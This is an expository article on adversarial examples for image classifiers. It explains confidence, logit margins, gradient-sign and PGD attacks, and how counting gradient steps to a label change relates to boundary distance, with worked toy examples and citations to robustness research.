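# Measuring how easily a classifier's confident prediction can be changed: gradient steps and distance to another class

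## Classifiers, confidence and adversarial inputs

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using constants, called weights, that come from training on labelled pictures. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, well-chosen change to the pixels can change a network's label, even when the network gave the original label with near-total confidence. To measure how easily a confident prediction can be changed, they can alter the picture in small steps that lower the classifier's confidence in its label, and record how many steps, or how much total change, it takes before the label changes.

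### From pixels to a label

A toy classifier can illustrate the terms. Its input is an image of three grey pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its possible labels are "cat" and "dog". It computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The cat logit is six times the first pixel, and the dog logit is eight times the second. The third pixel doesn't affect either score yet. The image (0.9, 0.3, 0) therefore scores 5.4 for cat and 2.4 for dog. A real network has thousands of pixel values and often millions of weights between pixels and scores, but it also produces a short list of logits.

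The softmax function then converts logits $z_j$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

For the toy image, this gives 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, so the label is cat. *Confidence* is the probability of the predicted class, here 0.95. The *logit margin* is the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, here 3.0. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses the same two definitions. Softmax does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

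The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. In the toy case it is the flat sheet where six times the first pixel equals eight times the second. In a network it is a curved surface in a space with one dimension for every pixel value, or 3,072 dimensions for a 32 by 32 colour image. The *boundary distance* of an image is the length of the smallest change that alters its label. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls this the input space margin, and other papers call it the minimum distortion or robust radius. Nobody can compute it exactly for deep networks in general, so researchers search for a small change that alters the label. The length of any such change is an upper limit on the boundary distance.

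### The input gradient and the length of a change

A gradient lists how fast an output changes as each adjustable number increases. In training, those numbers are the classifier's weights, but this measurement keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels instead.

Picture a hilly coast. A position on the map stands for an image, height above the sea for the logit margin of the starting label, and the shoreline for the decision boundary. The input gradient points straight uphill. One gradient step means walking a set length straight downhill, then checking the slope again, because the ground may now fall away in another direction. (Training, in this picture, reshapes the land under a walker who stands still.)

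The gradient of the toy classifier's margin is (6, −8, 0) everywhere. To reduce the margin, each step darkens the first pixel, brightens the second and leaves the third unchanged. Steps of length 0.1 give the following results.

| Steps taken | Image | Logit margin | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0.30, 0) | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | (0.84, 0.38, 0) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | (0.78, 0.46, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
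| 3 | (0.72, 0.54, 0) | 0.0 | 0.50 |

The third step lands on the boundary, and any further movement makes the image a dog.

The steps add up to a total change of (−0.18, +0.24, 0). The length of this change depends on the norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into one number. The *Euclidean norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.30 here. The *maximum norm* is the size of the largest single change, which is 0.24. The nearest point on the boundary also depends on the norm. Under the maximum norm, the nearest point is the one reached by changing both pixels equally, by about 0.21 each, although its Euclidean distance is slightly more than 0.30.

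On real images, the maximum norm and the Euclidean norm of the same change can differ greatly. Changing each of 3,072 pixel values by 8/255, a common limit in this research, gives a maximum norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 1.74, so a distance means little unless its norm is given. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) point out in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* that neither norm tracks how different two pictures look to a person, and they regard the choice between the two as arbitrary in practice.

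### Natural and adversarial inputs

A *natural input* is a picture that nobody has altered to influence the classifier. It is a *training input* if researchers used it to set the weights, and a *test input* if they held it back to check the finished classifier. An *adversarial input*, or adversarial example, is one that somebody has altered to make the classifier label it wrongly. It is usually made by slightly changing a natural image, and here the term refers only to inputs made that way.

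Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, trace deliberate evasion of classifiers to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that changing a few words could get a spam message past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Two groups with different aims later discovered that small changes to an input could also fool neural networks. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest Euclidean change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see which features of an image the network relied on, and expected visible changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost imperceptible.

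*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) is a computer security paper, presented at a conference in 2013 and posted online four years later. The researchers studied how easily a malicious file could slip past a detector, and illustrated their method on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. Starting from a "3", they took repeated gradient steps on the pixels, each changing the total grey level by 10, up to a limit of 5,000. The classifier, a simple one that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, soon labelled the image "7", although even after 500 steps it only weakly resembled a 7.

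Their paper also distinguishes minimal changes to an input from maximum-confidence changes, and much of the later evidence depends on this distinction. An attacker only needs to move an input just past the boundary, but a defender can undo that by shifting the decision threshold slightly. The attacker therefore does better to keep changing the input until the classifier gives the wrong label with high confidence. Biggio and Roli later argued that minimal changes suit the study of a classifier's sensitivity, and that maximum-confidence changes suit a security test. Only minimal changes guarantee that the resulting input is close to the boundary.

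### One large step or many small ones

Szegedy and colleagues used a slow, general-purpose optimiser. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label $y$ shrinks, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$, so the maximum norm of the change is $\varepsilon$. On the toy image with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it gives (0.65, 0.55, 0), which scores 3.9 for cat and 4.4 for dog. The method was based on the idea that many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score when they all push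 it in the same direction.

It worked well on the networks of the time. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images and assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

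A single step trusts the slope at the starting point for the whole journey. On curved ground that is a poor bet, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the obvious repair: take the same step many times at a smaller size, recompute the gradient each time, and clip the pixels so that the image never strays more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this as a case of *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

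$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. If a step leaves the permitted region, the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest point inside. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, PGD on the toy image takes two full steps, leaves the region on the third, and is projected back to (0.65, 0.55, 0), where the single step ended. The two methods give the same result because the toy gradient points the same way everywhere. In a network, the gradient's direction varies, so repeated steps usually reach a higher loss than a single step.

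PGD in this form keeps taking steps to increase the loss even after the input crosses the boundary, until it reaches the number of steps the experimenter has set. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and that runs from different random starting points ended at similar values. A *minimum-norm attack* instead searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

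Any of these searches can be untargeted, accepting any wrong label, or targeted, accepting only a label chosen in advance. Biggio and Roli prefer the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific", since in security a "targeted" attack can also mean one aimed at a particular victim. A handwritten 3 has nine targeted distances, one for each wrong digit, and the untargeted distance is the smallest of them. The average distance to randomly chosen targets will therefore be larger than the average untargeted distance, even for the same images and classifier.

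### Why confidence does not give the distance

The question is how far an input must move, or how many gradient steps it must take, before its label changes, and whether the answer differs between natural, adversarial and training inputs. Confidence would be a convenient measure if it tracked distance to the boundary. *RAT* (2025) applies the idea that inputs near the boundary deserve less confidence than inputs far from it, using estimated boundary distance as a confidence score to catch mislabelled inputs. In the toy walk, confidence and distance also shrank together.

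But rescaling the logits changes the confidence without moving the boundary. Doubling both toy scores raises the confidence from 0.95 to 0.998 but doesn't change any image's label or distance from the boundary. Before measuring distances, Tanay and colleagues rescaled each network's logits so that its median confidence on test images was 0.95, because the median was typically closer to 1 without the adjustment.

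As *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) stresses, softmax probabilities flatten out quickly away from the boundary, and information about distance is lost. With two classes, a margin of 6 gives a confidence of 0.998 and a margin of 12 gives 0.99999. When the predicted probability is close to 1, the gradient of the loss also nearly vanishes (*saturation*), so the search can stall and make an input seem far from the boundary even when it isn't. Biggio and colleagues had a similar problem in 2013. Their neural networks seemed much harder to evade than their other classifiers, and they attributed this to regions so flat that the descent stopped after a few steps.

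The logit margin escapes the flattening, but it records only the height of the starting point, and the distance to the shore depends on the steepness of the ground as well. Kalita and Singh prove a simple inequality that connects the two. If the logits can change by at most $L$ times the Euclidean length of a change to the input, then no change shorter than

$$\frac{\text{logit margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

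can alter the label. For the toy classifier $L$ is 8 and the guaranteed distance is 0.27, a little under the true 0.30. Now let the third pixel count, and subtract 100 times its value from the cat score. If that pixel is black in every natural image, all natural images keep exactly the scores, margins and confidences they had. Yet raising it from 0 to 0.03 now brings the cat to the boundary, so the distance has fallen tenfold at an unchanged confidence of 0.95.

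Tanay and colleagues proved the general form of this for linear classifiers, then made a similar change to a small network trained on photographs of house numbers. The original and altered networks both scored 92.0% on test images, but the median Euclidean change needed to reach a target class with a confidence of 0.95 was 1.5 for the original and 0.067 for the altered one. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) contains a related theorem that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at some point and still change arbitrarily sharply right next to it.

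These examples were constructed, so they do not show how unreliable the margin is in networks that nobody has tampered with. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this in 2024 on 32 networks whose training had included adversarial inputs, a standard defence. They estimated the boundary distance of each of 10,000 test images and compared the rankings by distance and by logit margin, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.43 and 0.28 for the other two. So the margin is often a decent guide to which of two natural images is nearer the boundary, at least in networks trained this way, but one cannot know in advance whether this holds for a given network.

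A classifier can be more confident on adversarial images than on clean ones. Kalita and Singh attacked images using PGD with a maximum-norm limit of 2/255 and measured how well confidence distinguished the clean images from the attacked ones. Their measure amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen clean image has higher confidence than a randomly chosen attacked one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.37, which means the attacked image had the higher confidence more often than not.

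## Defining the step count: where to start, when to stop, how to step

To count steps, an experimenter needs a starting input, a rule for moving it and a condition for stopping. Let $x_0$ be the starting input and $k$ the label the classifier gives it. The search produces a series of altered inputs, called iterates:

$$x_{n+1} = \Pi\big(x_n + \alpha\, d(x_n)\big)$$

Here $d(x_n)$ is a direction based on the gradient at the current iterate, and $\alpha$ and $\Pi$ are the step size and the projection, as in PGD. If $E$ is the set of inputs that meet the exit condition, the *step count* is

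$$N(x_0) = \min\{\,n \ge 0 : x_n \in E\,\}$$

Every search also has a step limit. If a run reaches the limit before it meets the stopping condition, it is *censored*, and the experimenter knows only that the count is higher than the limit.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition in a test for adversarial images. Other papers count slightly differently. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes a fixed number of steps and counts the iterates that the classifier labels correctly. This count agrees with the formula unless the path returns to the correct class after leaving it. If the classifier mislabels the iterate at step 3 but labels it correctly at step 4, the formula gives 3 and the algorithm gives at least 4. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) starts numbering at 0 with the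 first altered image, so an image that is misclassified after one step has a count of 0, where the formula gives 1.

### A linear example

With a linear classifier, we can calculate the effect of each choice exactly. Suppose it classifies an image $x$ of 3,072 pixels as A or B. The logit margin of A over B is $z = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant and each weight in $w$ is either +0.05 or −0.05. The confidence in A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

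The sizes of the weights add up to 153.6, and their squares add up to 7.68, so the Euclidean length of $w$ is 2.77. The distance from an input to the boundary is its margin divided by 153.6 in the maximum norm, or by 2.77 in the Euclidean norm. Consider two inputs that the classifier labels A, one with a confidence of 0.99 and the other with a confidence of 0.999999:

| | 0.99 input | 0.999999 input |
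|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 4.595 | 13.82 |
| Boundary distance, maximum norm | 7.6/255 | 22.9/255 |
| Boundary distance, Euclidean norm | 1.66 | 4.99 |

The second input is three times as far from the boundary as the first. Suppose the search takes sign steps, as PGD does. With a step size of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, each step lowers the margin by 153.6/255, or 0.602. The 0.99 input therefore changes label at step 8 and the 0.999999 input at step 23, a ratio close to the true one. (Both calculations assume that no pixel starts so near black or white that it runs out of room.)

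### The starting input and its label

Durgule measured only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and defined failure as the first step at which the predicted label differs from the true one. Since the original prediction for these images is the true label, stopping when the prediction first changes would give the same step count.

The choice between the true label and the predicted label matters a great deal for adversarial inputs, which the classifier mislabels from the start. Measured against the true label, every adversarial input has a count of 0, and the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues also gives 0 to an image that is misclassified throughout. To compare adversarial inputs with natural ones, the search has to stop when the prediction changes from its initial label $k$ in both cases, and its loss has to use $k$ as well. The allowed range should also be centred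 on the adversarial input itself, because a range centred on the original natural image would restrict movement more in some directions than in others. Boundary distance needs no true label either, as *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out, so researchers can estimate it for unlabelled images.

Many PGD searches add random noise to the image before the first step. Durgule moved each pixel by a random amount, up to the full allowed change $\varepsilon$. The noise helps to find weak points that a search from the original image would miss, but the step count doesn't include the distance the noise moves the image, and the same image can have a different count on each run. In the linear example, the noise would barely change the margin. The simplest way to get a count for one input is to start from exactly that input. Another option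 is to repeat the search from several random starts and report the spread.

The step count also depends on the starting confidence. If stepping stops once confidence falls below a threshold, an input that starts below the threshold has a count of 0. If one group of inputs starts at 0.99 and another at 0.999999, their counts can differ for that reason alone, so a comparison should report the starting confidences or margins of both groups.

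### When to stop

The search can stop when confidence in the starting label falls below a threshold, when the label changes, or when the input reaches a chosen target class. On the 0.99 input, sign steps of 1/255 bring the confidence below 0.9 at step 4 and change the label at step 8. Tanay and colleagues stopped only when the classifier gave the target class a probability of 0.95. Under that rule, the same path takes 13 steps, five of them after the label changes.

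On any single path, these stopping points come in a fixed order. The label can't change while the starting class has a probability above 0.5, so stopping when that probability falls below a threshold above 0.5 never takes more steps than stopping when the label changes. The iterate can't reach a target class before leaving its starting class. Yu and colleagues distinguish a count to any other class, $K_u$, from a count to a chosen class, $K_t$. These usually come from separate searches with different losses, so $K_u$ isn't guaranteed to be smaller.

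A confidence exit measures the number of steps needed to leave the *high-confidence region*, the connected set of inputs around the starting point on which the classifier gives the same class at least the threshold probability. The size of that region depends on the scale of the logits. Tripling both logits of the linear classifier leaves the boundary in place but raises the confidence of the 0.99 input to 0.999999. That input still changes label at step 8, but it now falls below 0.9 at step 7 instead of step 4. Counts based on a confidence threshold are therefore comparable between two classifiers only if the experimenter first puts their logits on a common scale. The threshold also changes how inputs compare within one classifier. With the original logits, the 0.999999 input needs 20 steps to fall below 0.9, five times as many as the 0.99 input, but only about three times as many steps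 to change label.

### The loss and the step rule

A search usually increases the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the starting label. For the linear classifier the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,w$$

The direction comes from the weights and never changes. The length contains the factor $1-p$, which is 0.01 for the first input and 0.000001 for the second, even though the margin is equally steep at both. This is saturation in its simplest form. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the formula for any number of classes:

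$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_k)\,\nabla_x z_k + \sum_{i \ne k} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Every term shrinks as $p_k$ approaches 1, because the other probabilities have to add up to $1-p_k$.

Now replace the sign steps with steps along the raw gradient, using a step size of 1. Each step moves the image by $-(1-p)\,w$ and lowers the margin by $7.68\,(1-p)$. Since $1-p = 1/(1+e^z)$, the margin falls by about $7.68/(1+e^z)$ per step. Treating the steps as continuous motion gives an estimate of the total:

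$$N \approx \frac{1}{7.68}\int_0^z (1+e^u)\,du = \frac{z + e^z - 1}{7.68}$$

The estimate for the 0.99 input is 13.4 steps. Computing the steps one at a time gives 16, because each step uses the factor at its starting point, where the factor is smallest. The estimate for the 0.999999 input is about 130,000 steps, and the difference between continuous and separate steps is negligible. About 117,000 of those steps only lower the confidence from 0.999999 to 0.99999. The second input is three times as far from the boundary as the first but takes about 8,000 times as many steps.

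The raw count is just as sensitive to the scale of the logits. Tripling the logits, as above, increases the number of raw gradient steps for the 0.99 input from 16 to about 14,000 but leaves its distance to the boundary at 1.66.

Sign steps avoid this because they discard the gradient's length. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) proves that multiplying the loss gradient by a positive factor does not change a sign step. Dividing the gradient by its Euclidean length, as Tanay and colleagues did, also removes the effect of such a factor. Their search takes fixed-length steps along the normalised gradient of the target's probability and clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 after each step.

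Neither rule helps when the computed gradient is exactly zero. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. If the program then computes $1-p$ from the rounded value, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network that its designers had presented as robust. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD achieved little, but dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes the same failure and presents a search that avoids it by using gradients of logit differences.

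A different loss can also remove the factor. The gradient of the logit margin is $w$ in the linear example, so it doesn't shrink at high confidence. Croce and Hein propose dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, which makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. A third option is to raise the probability of the other class, instead of lowering that of the starting class, by using the loss $-\log p_B$. Its gradient contains the factor $1-p_B$, which is close to 1 when the classifier is confident in A. With two classes, both approaches move the input toward B, but with $-\log p_B$, raw gradient steps of size 1 change the label at step 1 for the 0.99 input and at step 2 for the 0.999999 input.

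| Loss and step rule | Step size | Steps, 0.99 input | Steps, 0.999999 input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, sign of gradient | 1/255 | 8 | 23 |
| Cross-entropy, gradient scaled to unit length | 0.1 | 17 | 50 |
| Logit margin, raw gradient | 0.1 | 6 | 18 |
| Cross-entropy away from A, raw gradient | 1 | 16 | about 130,000 |
| Cross-entropy towards B, raw gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The contrast between the last two rows probably explains why Yu and colleagues needed larger steps and more time to reach any other class than to reach a chosen one, although the nearest boundary can't be farther away than the chosen one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they used a step size of 0.005 and a limit of 200 steps for a chosen class. For any other class they had to use a step size of 0.2 and a limit of 1,000, because of over-saturated probabilities, they say. That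 search still took 4.5 seconds on an average natural image, against 0.4 seconds for a chosen class. They also report that on CIFAR-10 saturation made the search for any other class take excessively many steps on natural images. Their formula for a single step uses the raw gradient, and the step size of 0.2 is consistent with that, since a sign step of 0.2 would be almost seven times the 0.03 they allowed.

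In the table, raw steps on the logit margin give counts of 6 and 18, which track distance only because the margin has the same slope at both inputs. A raw step is longer where the margin is steeper. If two inputs are equally far from the boundary but the margin is twice as steep at one of them, that input starts with twice the margin but loses four times as much per step, so it needs about half as many steps. For counts to track distance, every step must therefore have the same length, in addition to avoiding saturation.

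### Step size and allowed range

The step size sets the resolution of the count. With sign steps of 8/255, the two inputs in the linear example have counts of 1 and 3, but with steps of 32/255 both have a count of 1. Something similar happened in Durgule's experiment, which used steps of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 6/255. On a network without adversarial training, the counts peaked sharply at the first step. This shows that the images are easy to push out of their class, but not which are easiest. Smaller steps separate the images better but take more computing time, since each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network.

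Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object that the step count is coarse. The measurements they criticise allow at most 10 steps, so only a handful of values are possible. They also found that some of the images that reached the limit were still easy to attack.

The allowed range of pixel changes determines whether an input has a finite step count. If no pixel may change by more than 8/255, the 0.99 input changes label only at step 8, when every pixel is at the edge of its range. The 0.999999 input still has a confidence of 0.9999 after the same eight steps. The projection cancels every later step, so raising the step limit from 20 to 20,000 would make no difference.

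The range also affects what a high count means. Each of Durgule's runs had 20 steps of $\varepsilon/4$. A pixel that always moves in the same direction crosses the whole range, from $-\varepsilon$ to $+\varepsilon$, in at most eight steps, so if the signs of the gradient never changed, the image would stop moving after step 8. Any later failure must involve a change of direction, usually while many pixels are already at the edge of the range. The count then reflects how long the search took to find a weak point within the range more than how far away the decision boundary is. If a count is meant to represent distance, the range must be wide enough for the path to cross that boundary before it reaches the edge.

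### Steps, path length and distance

On the hilly coast of the previous section, a walker who reaches the sea has covered a certain length of path. The straight line from the starting point to where the walker reached the water may be much shorter, and another stretch of shore may be closer still. For a search these are the *path length*, the *net displacement* and the boundary distance. If the search starts exactly at $x_0$, stops at a label change and takes no step longer than $\alpha$ in a given norm, then in that norm

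$$\text{boundary distance} \;\le\; \lVert x_N - x_0\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\lVert x_{n+1}-x_n\rVert \;\le\; N\alpha$$

A low count with short steps therefore proves that a boundary is near. A high count doesn't prove that the boundary is far, because the path may have been indirect or led to a distant part of the boundary when another part was closer. Zhang and colleagues use their count times the step size as an approximate distance, but the inequality shows that this product is only an upper limit on the distance.

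Even on a straight path, the total step length usually exceeds the distance to the boundary, because the last step goes past it. Each sign step of 1/255 on 3,072 pixels has a Euclidean length of 0.217, so the eight steps for the 0.99 input add up to 1.74, against a true distance of 1.66. The 16 raw gradient steps end 2.88 from the start. The first 13 remove only about half of the margin, and the factor $1-p$ then grows so fast that the last step is 1.28 long and ends far beyond the boundary. Checking a few points along the last step would locate the crossing more accurately.

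Curvature matters much more. In 3,072 dimensions, each step can be at right angles to all the earlier ones, and twenty such steps would end only about 4.5 step lengths from the start.

How straight real paths are varies with the network. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied networks with random, untrained weights, and proved that a single gradient step of suitable length is enough to change the sign of the output with high probability. The output and the slope of such a network are both of moderate size, so the distance the input has to move doesn't grow with the number of pixels. Over that distance the gradient hardly changes. One of their lemmas also applies to other networks. If $m$ is the logit margin, the linear estimate of the Euclidean boundary distance is

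$$\frac{m(x_0)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x_0)\rVert}$$

and the lemma limits the error of a single step of this length. If the gradient nowhere within that distance differs from its starting value by more than a tenth of its length, the step removes at least nine tenths of the margin. On the linear classifier the gradient doesn't change at all and the estimate is exact.

Training can make paths much less straight. Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained to resist single-step attacks can still fail under attacks with many steps. Durgule measured the change of direction with the cosine between successive gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. At the first step the mean was 0.76 (about 41 degrees) for a network trained against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 0.20 (about 79 degrees) for one trained against changes of up to 0.2. In the second network,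 then, the first gradient is a poor guide to the direction of the next. The experiment used one small architecture and one set of clothing images, so the exact values may not apply to other networks. According to *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022), networks respond more linearly with each step along a PGD path. If that holds generally, the step count is least reliable as a measure of distance at the start of a path.

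Wang and colleagues compare two searches on a single image, using the same network. With ordinary PGD, the loss stopped rising at about step 14, and the search reached its limit of 50 steps without changing the label. The second search chose a new step size at each step and used momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement. It changed the label at step 15 according to the paper's text, or step 14 according to a figure caption. The difference in results is entirely due to the search method.

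To fix this, they replaced the step count with the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. This measure needs no search, so it can't depend on the path, and it varies continuously. But it brings back the problem that softmax flattens at high confidence. The two inputs in the linear example have values of 0.98 and 0.999998, even though one is three times as far from the boundary as the other. A count of equal-length steps does show this difference, at least when the path is nearly straight.

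The number of steps can be used as a measure of distance when all steps have the same length in a stated norm, the path is nearly straight, the search ends before reaching the edge of the allowed range, and the steps are short compared with the distance. Durgule's cosine and the ratio of net displacement to path length are both checks on straightness that take little computation. With raw cross-entropy gradients, the count mostly reflects the starting confidence, whatever the shape of the path. Net displacement is also easy to record, and if the label has changed, it gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary even when the path is crooked.

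Anyone who publishes a step count should state:

- how they chose the starting inputs, how confident the classifier was in them, and whether the search began with random noise;
- the exit condition, including any threshold or target class, and whether it refers to the predicted or the true label;
- the loss, and any rescaling of the logits;
- the step rule, the step size and its norm, and whether the first step counts as 0 or 1;
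- the allowed range and the input at its centre;
- the limit on steps, and how many runs reached it;
- the net displacement at the exit, in a stated norm.

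## Why natural images lie only a few steps from another class

On an ordinary classifier, trained without adversarial inputs, step counts for natural images are usually very small. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a photograph by taking a single sign step that moved no pixel by more than the smallest amount an 8-bit image file can record. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) estimates boundary distances for two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. For a quarter of the images, the Euclidean distance was at most about 0.0002 of the length of a typical image. For an image whose 3,072 pixel values are all mid-grey, that is about 0.006, while one sign step of 1/255 has a length of 0.217. The images came from a generator network instead of a camera, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many counts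 will be 1 unless the steps are much smaller than 1/255.

Researchers disagree about why natural images lie so close to the boundary with another class. Some attribute it to the classifier's slope, others to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and others to patterns in the training images.

### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues begin with a linear classifier. If an image has $n$ pixel values, the weights have an average size of $m$, and every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

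$$\varepsilon\, m\, n$$

Adding pixels leaves the maximum norm of the change at $\varepsilon$ but increases the effect on the score. In the linear example of the previous section, one sign step of 1/255 lowers the margin by 0.602. If every pixel moved by the same amount but randomly up or down, the effects would mostly cancel, and the margin would typically change by only 0.011. The sign step is about 55 times as effective, a factor equal to the square root of 3,072. A classifier's label can therefore stay the same under visible random noise but change after a coordinated step too small to see.

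Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes to an image can change a deep network's prediction because the network is too linear. Earlier explanations had attributed this to extreme nonlinearity. They trained a purely linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a sign step of 0.25. They point out that deep networks consist largely of parts that designers chose because nearly linear behaviour makes networks easier to train. The most common part, the ReLU, passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

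Goodfellow and colleagues also count the success of their one-step attack on deep networks as evidence. That is reasonable for ordinary networks, but it doesn't extend to all trained ones, since the gradient turns sharply in one of Durgule's networks. They note that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, so their explanation concerns what ordinary training tends to produce.

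### How the effect grows with image size

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that the total effect of a sign step, $\varepsilon m n$, grows like $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$ under the usual choice of initial weights. Before training, designers usually give a neuron with $n$ inputs random weights with a variance proportional to $1/n$, so that its output has a similar size however many inputs it has. The average weight size $m$ then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the total effect grows like $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$. An image with 64 times as many pixels is therefore about 8 times as easy to push across the boundary, not 64 times as it would be if $m$ stayed fixed.

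The same rule provably holds for deep networks. The gradient of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are random with mean zero, the cross terms between different paths average to zero when the gradient is squared, and the expected squared gradient is the number of active paths times the average squared product. A wider layer creates more paths but also has smaller weights, and the two effects cancel exactly. The expected squared gradient is $1/n$ per pixel, whatever the number or width of the layers. The Euclidean length of the gradient therefore doesn't depend on image size, while the sum of its absolute entries, which determines the effect of a sign step, grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

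The proof assumes that weights have a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the neuron's number of inputs, and that they are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a neuron. It also assumes that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. These assumptions describe a network before training and fail afterwards. The theorem also does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer in many current networks.

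Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore checked the rule on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained separate networks for each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries still grew like $\sqrt{n}$, even though accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this growth. Enough of it removed almost all the growth, but accuracy began to fall at about the same point. The growth was similar on ImageNet photographs reduced to different sizes.

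Enlarging an image from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the number of pixel values by 64, so the rule predicts that a sign step becomes eight times as effective. An input with a confidence of 0.99 that needed eight sign steps of 1/255 would need only one, if its margin stayed the same. Its Euclidean distance to another class wouldn't change, but the image's own Euclidean norm would be eight times as large. A typical step count for small images is therefore a poor guide to the count for large ones. Networks also became much easier to attack when training continued after the training loss had reached its minimum, even though the extra training could still improve test accuracy.

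### Why one step is enough on a random network

The single-step theorem of Bubeck and colleagues proves the linear explanation for random networks with a single layer of $k$ neurons. The input $x$ has $d$ entries and a length of $\sqrt{d}$. Neuron $\ell$ multiplies the entries by its own random weights $w_\ell$, a vector of length about 1, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function $\psi$, such as the ReLU, to the sum. The network multiplies each neuron's result by a random sign $a_\ell$, either +1 or −1, adds the results together and divides the total by $\sqrt{k}$. The label is the sign of this output, $f(x)$.

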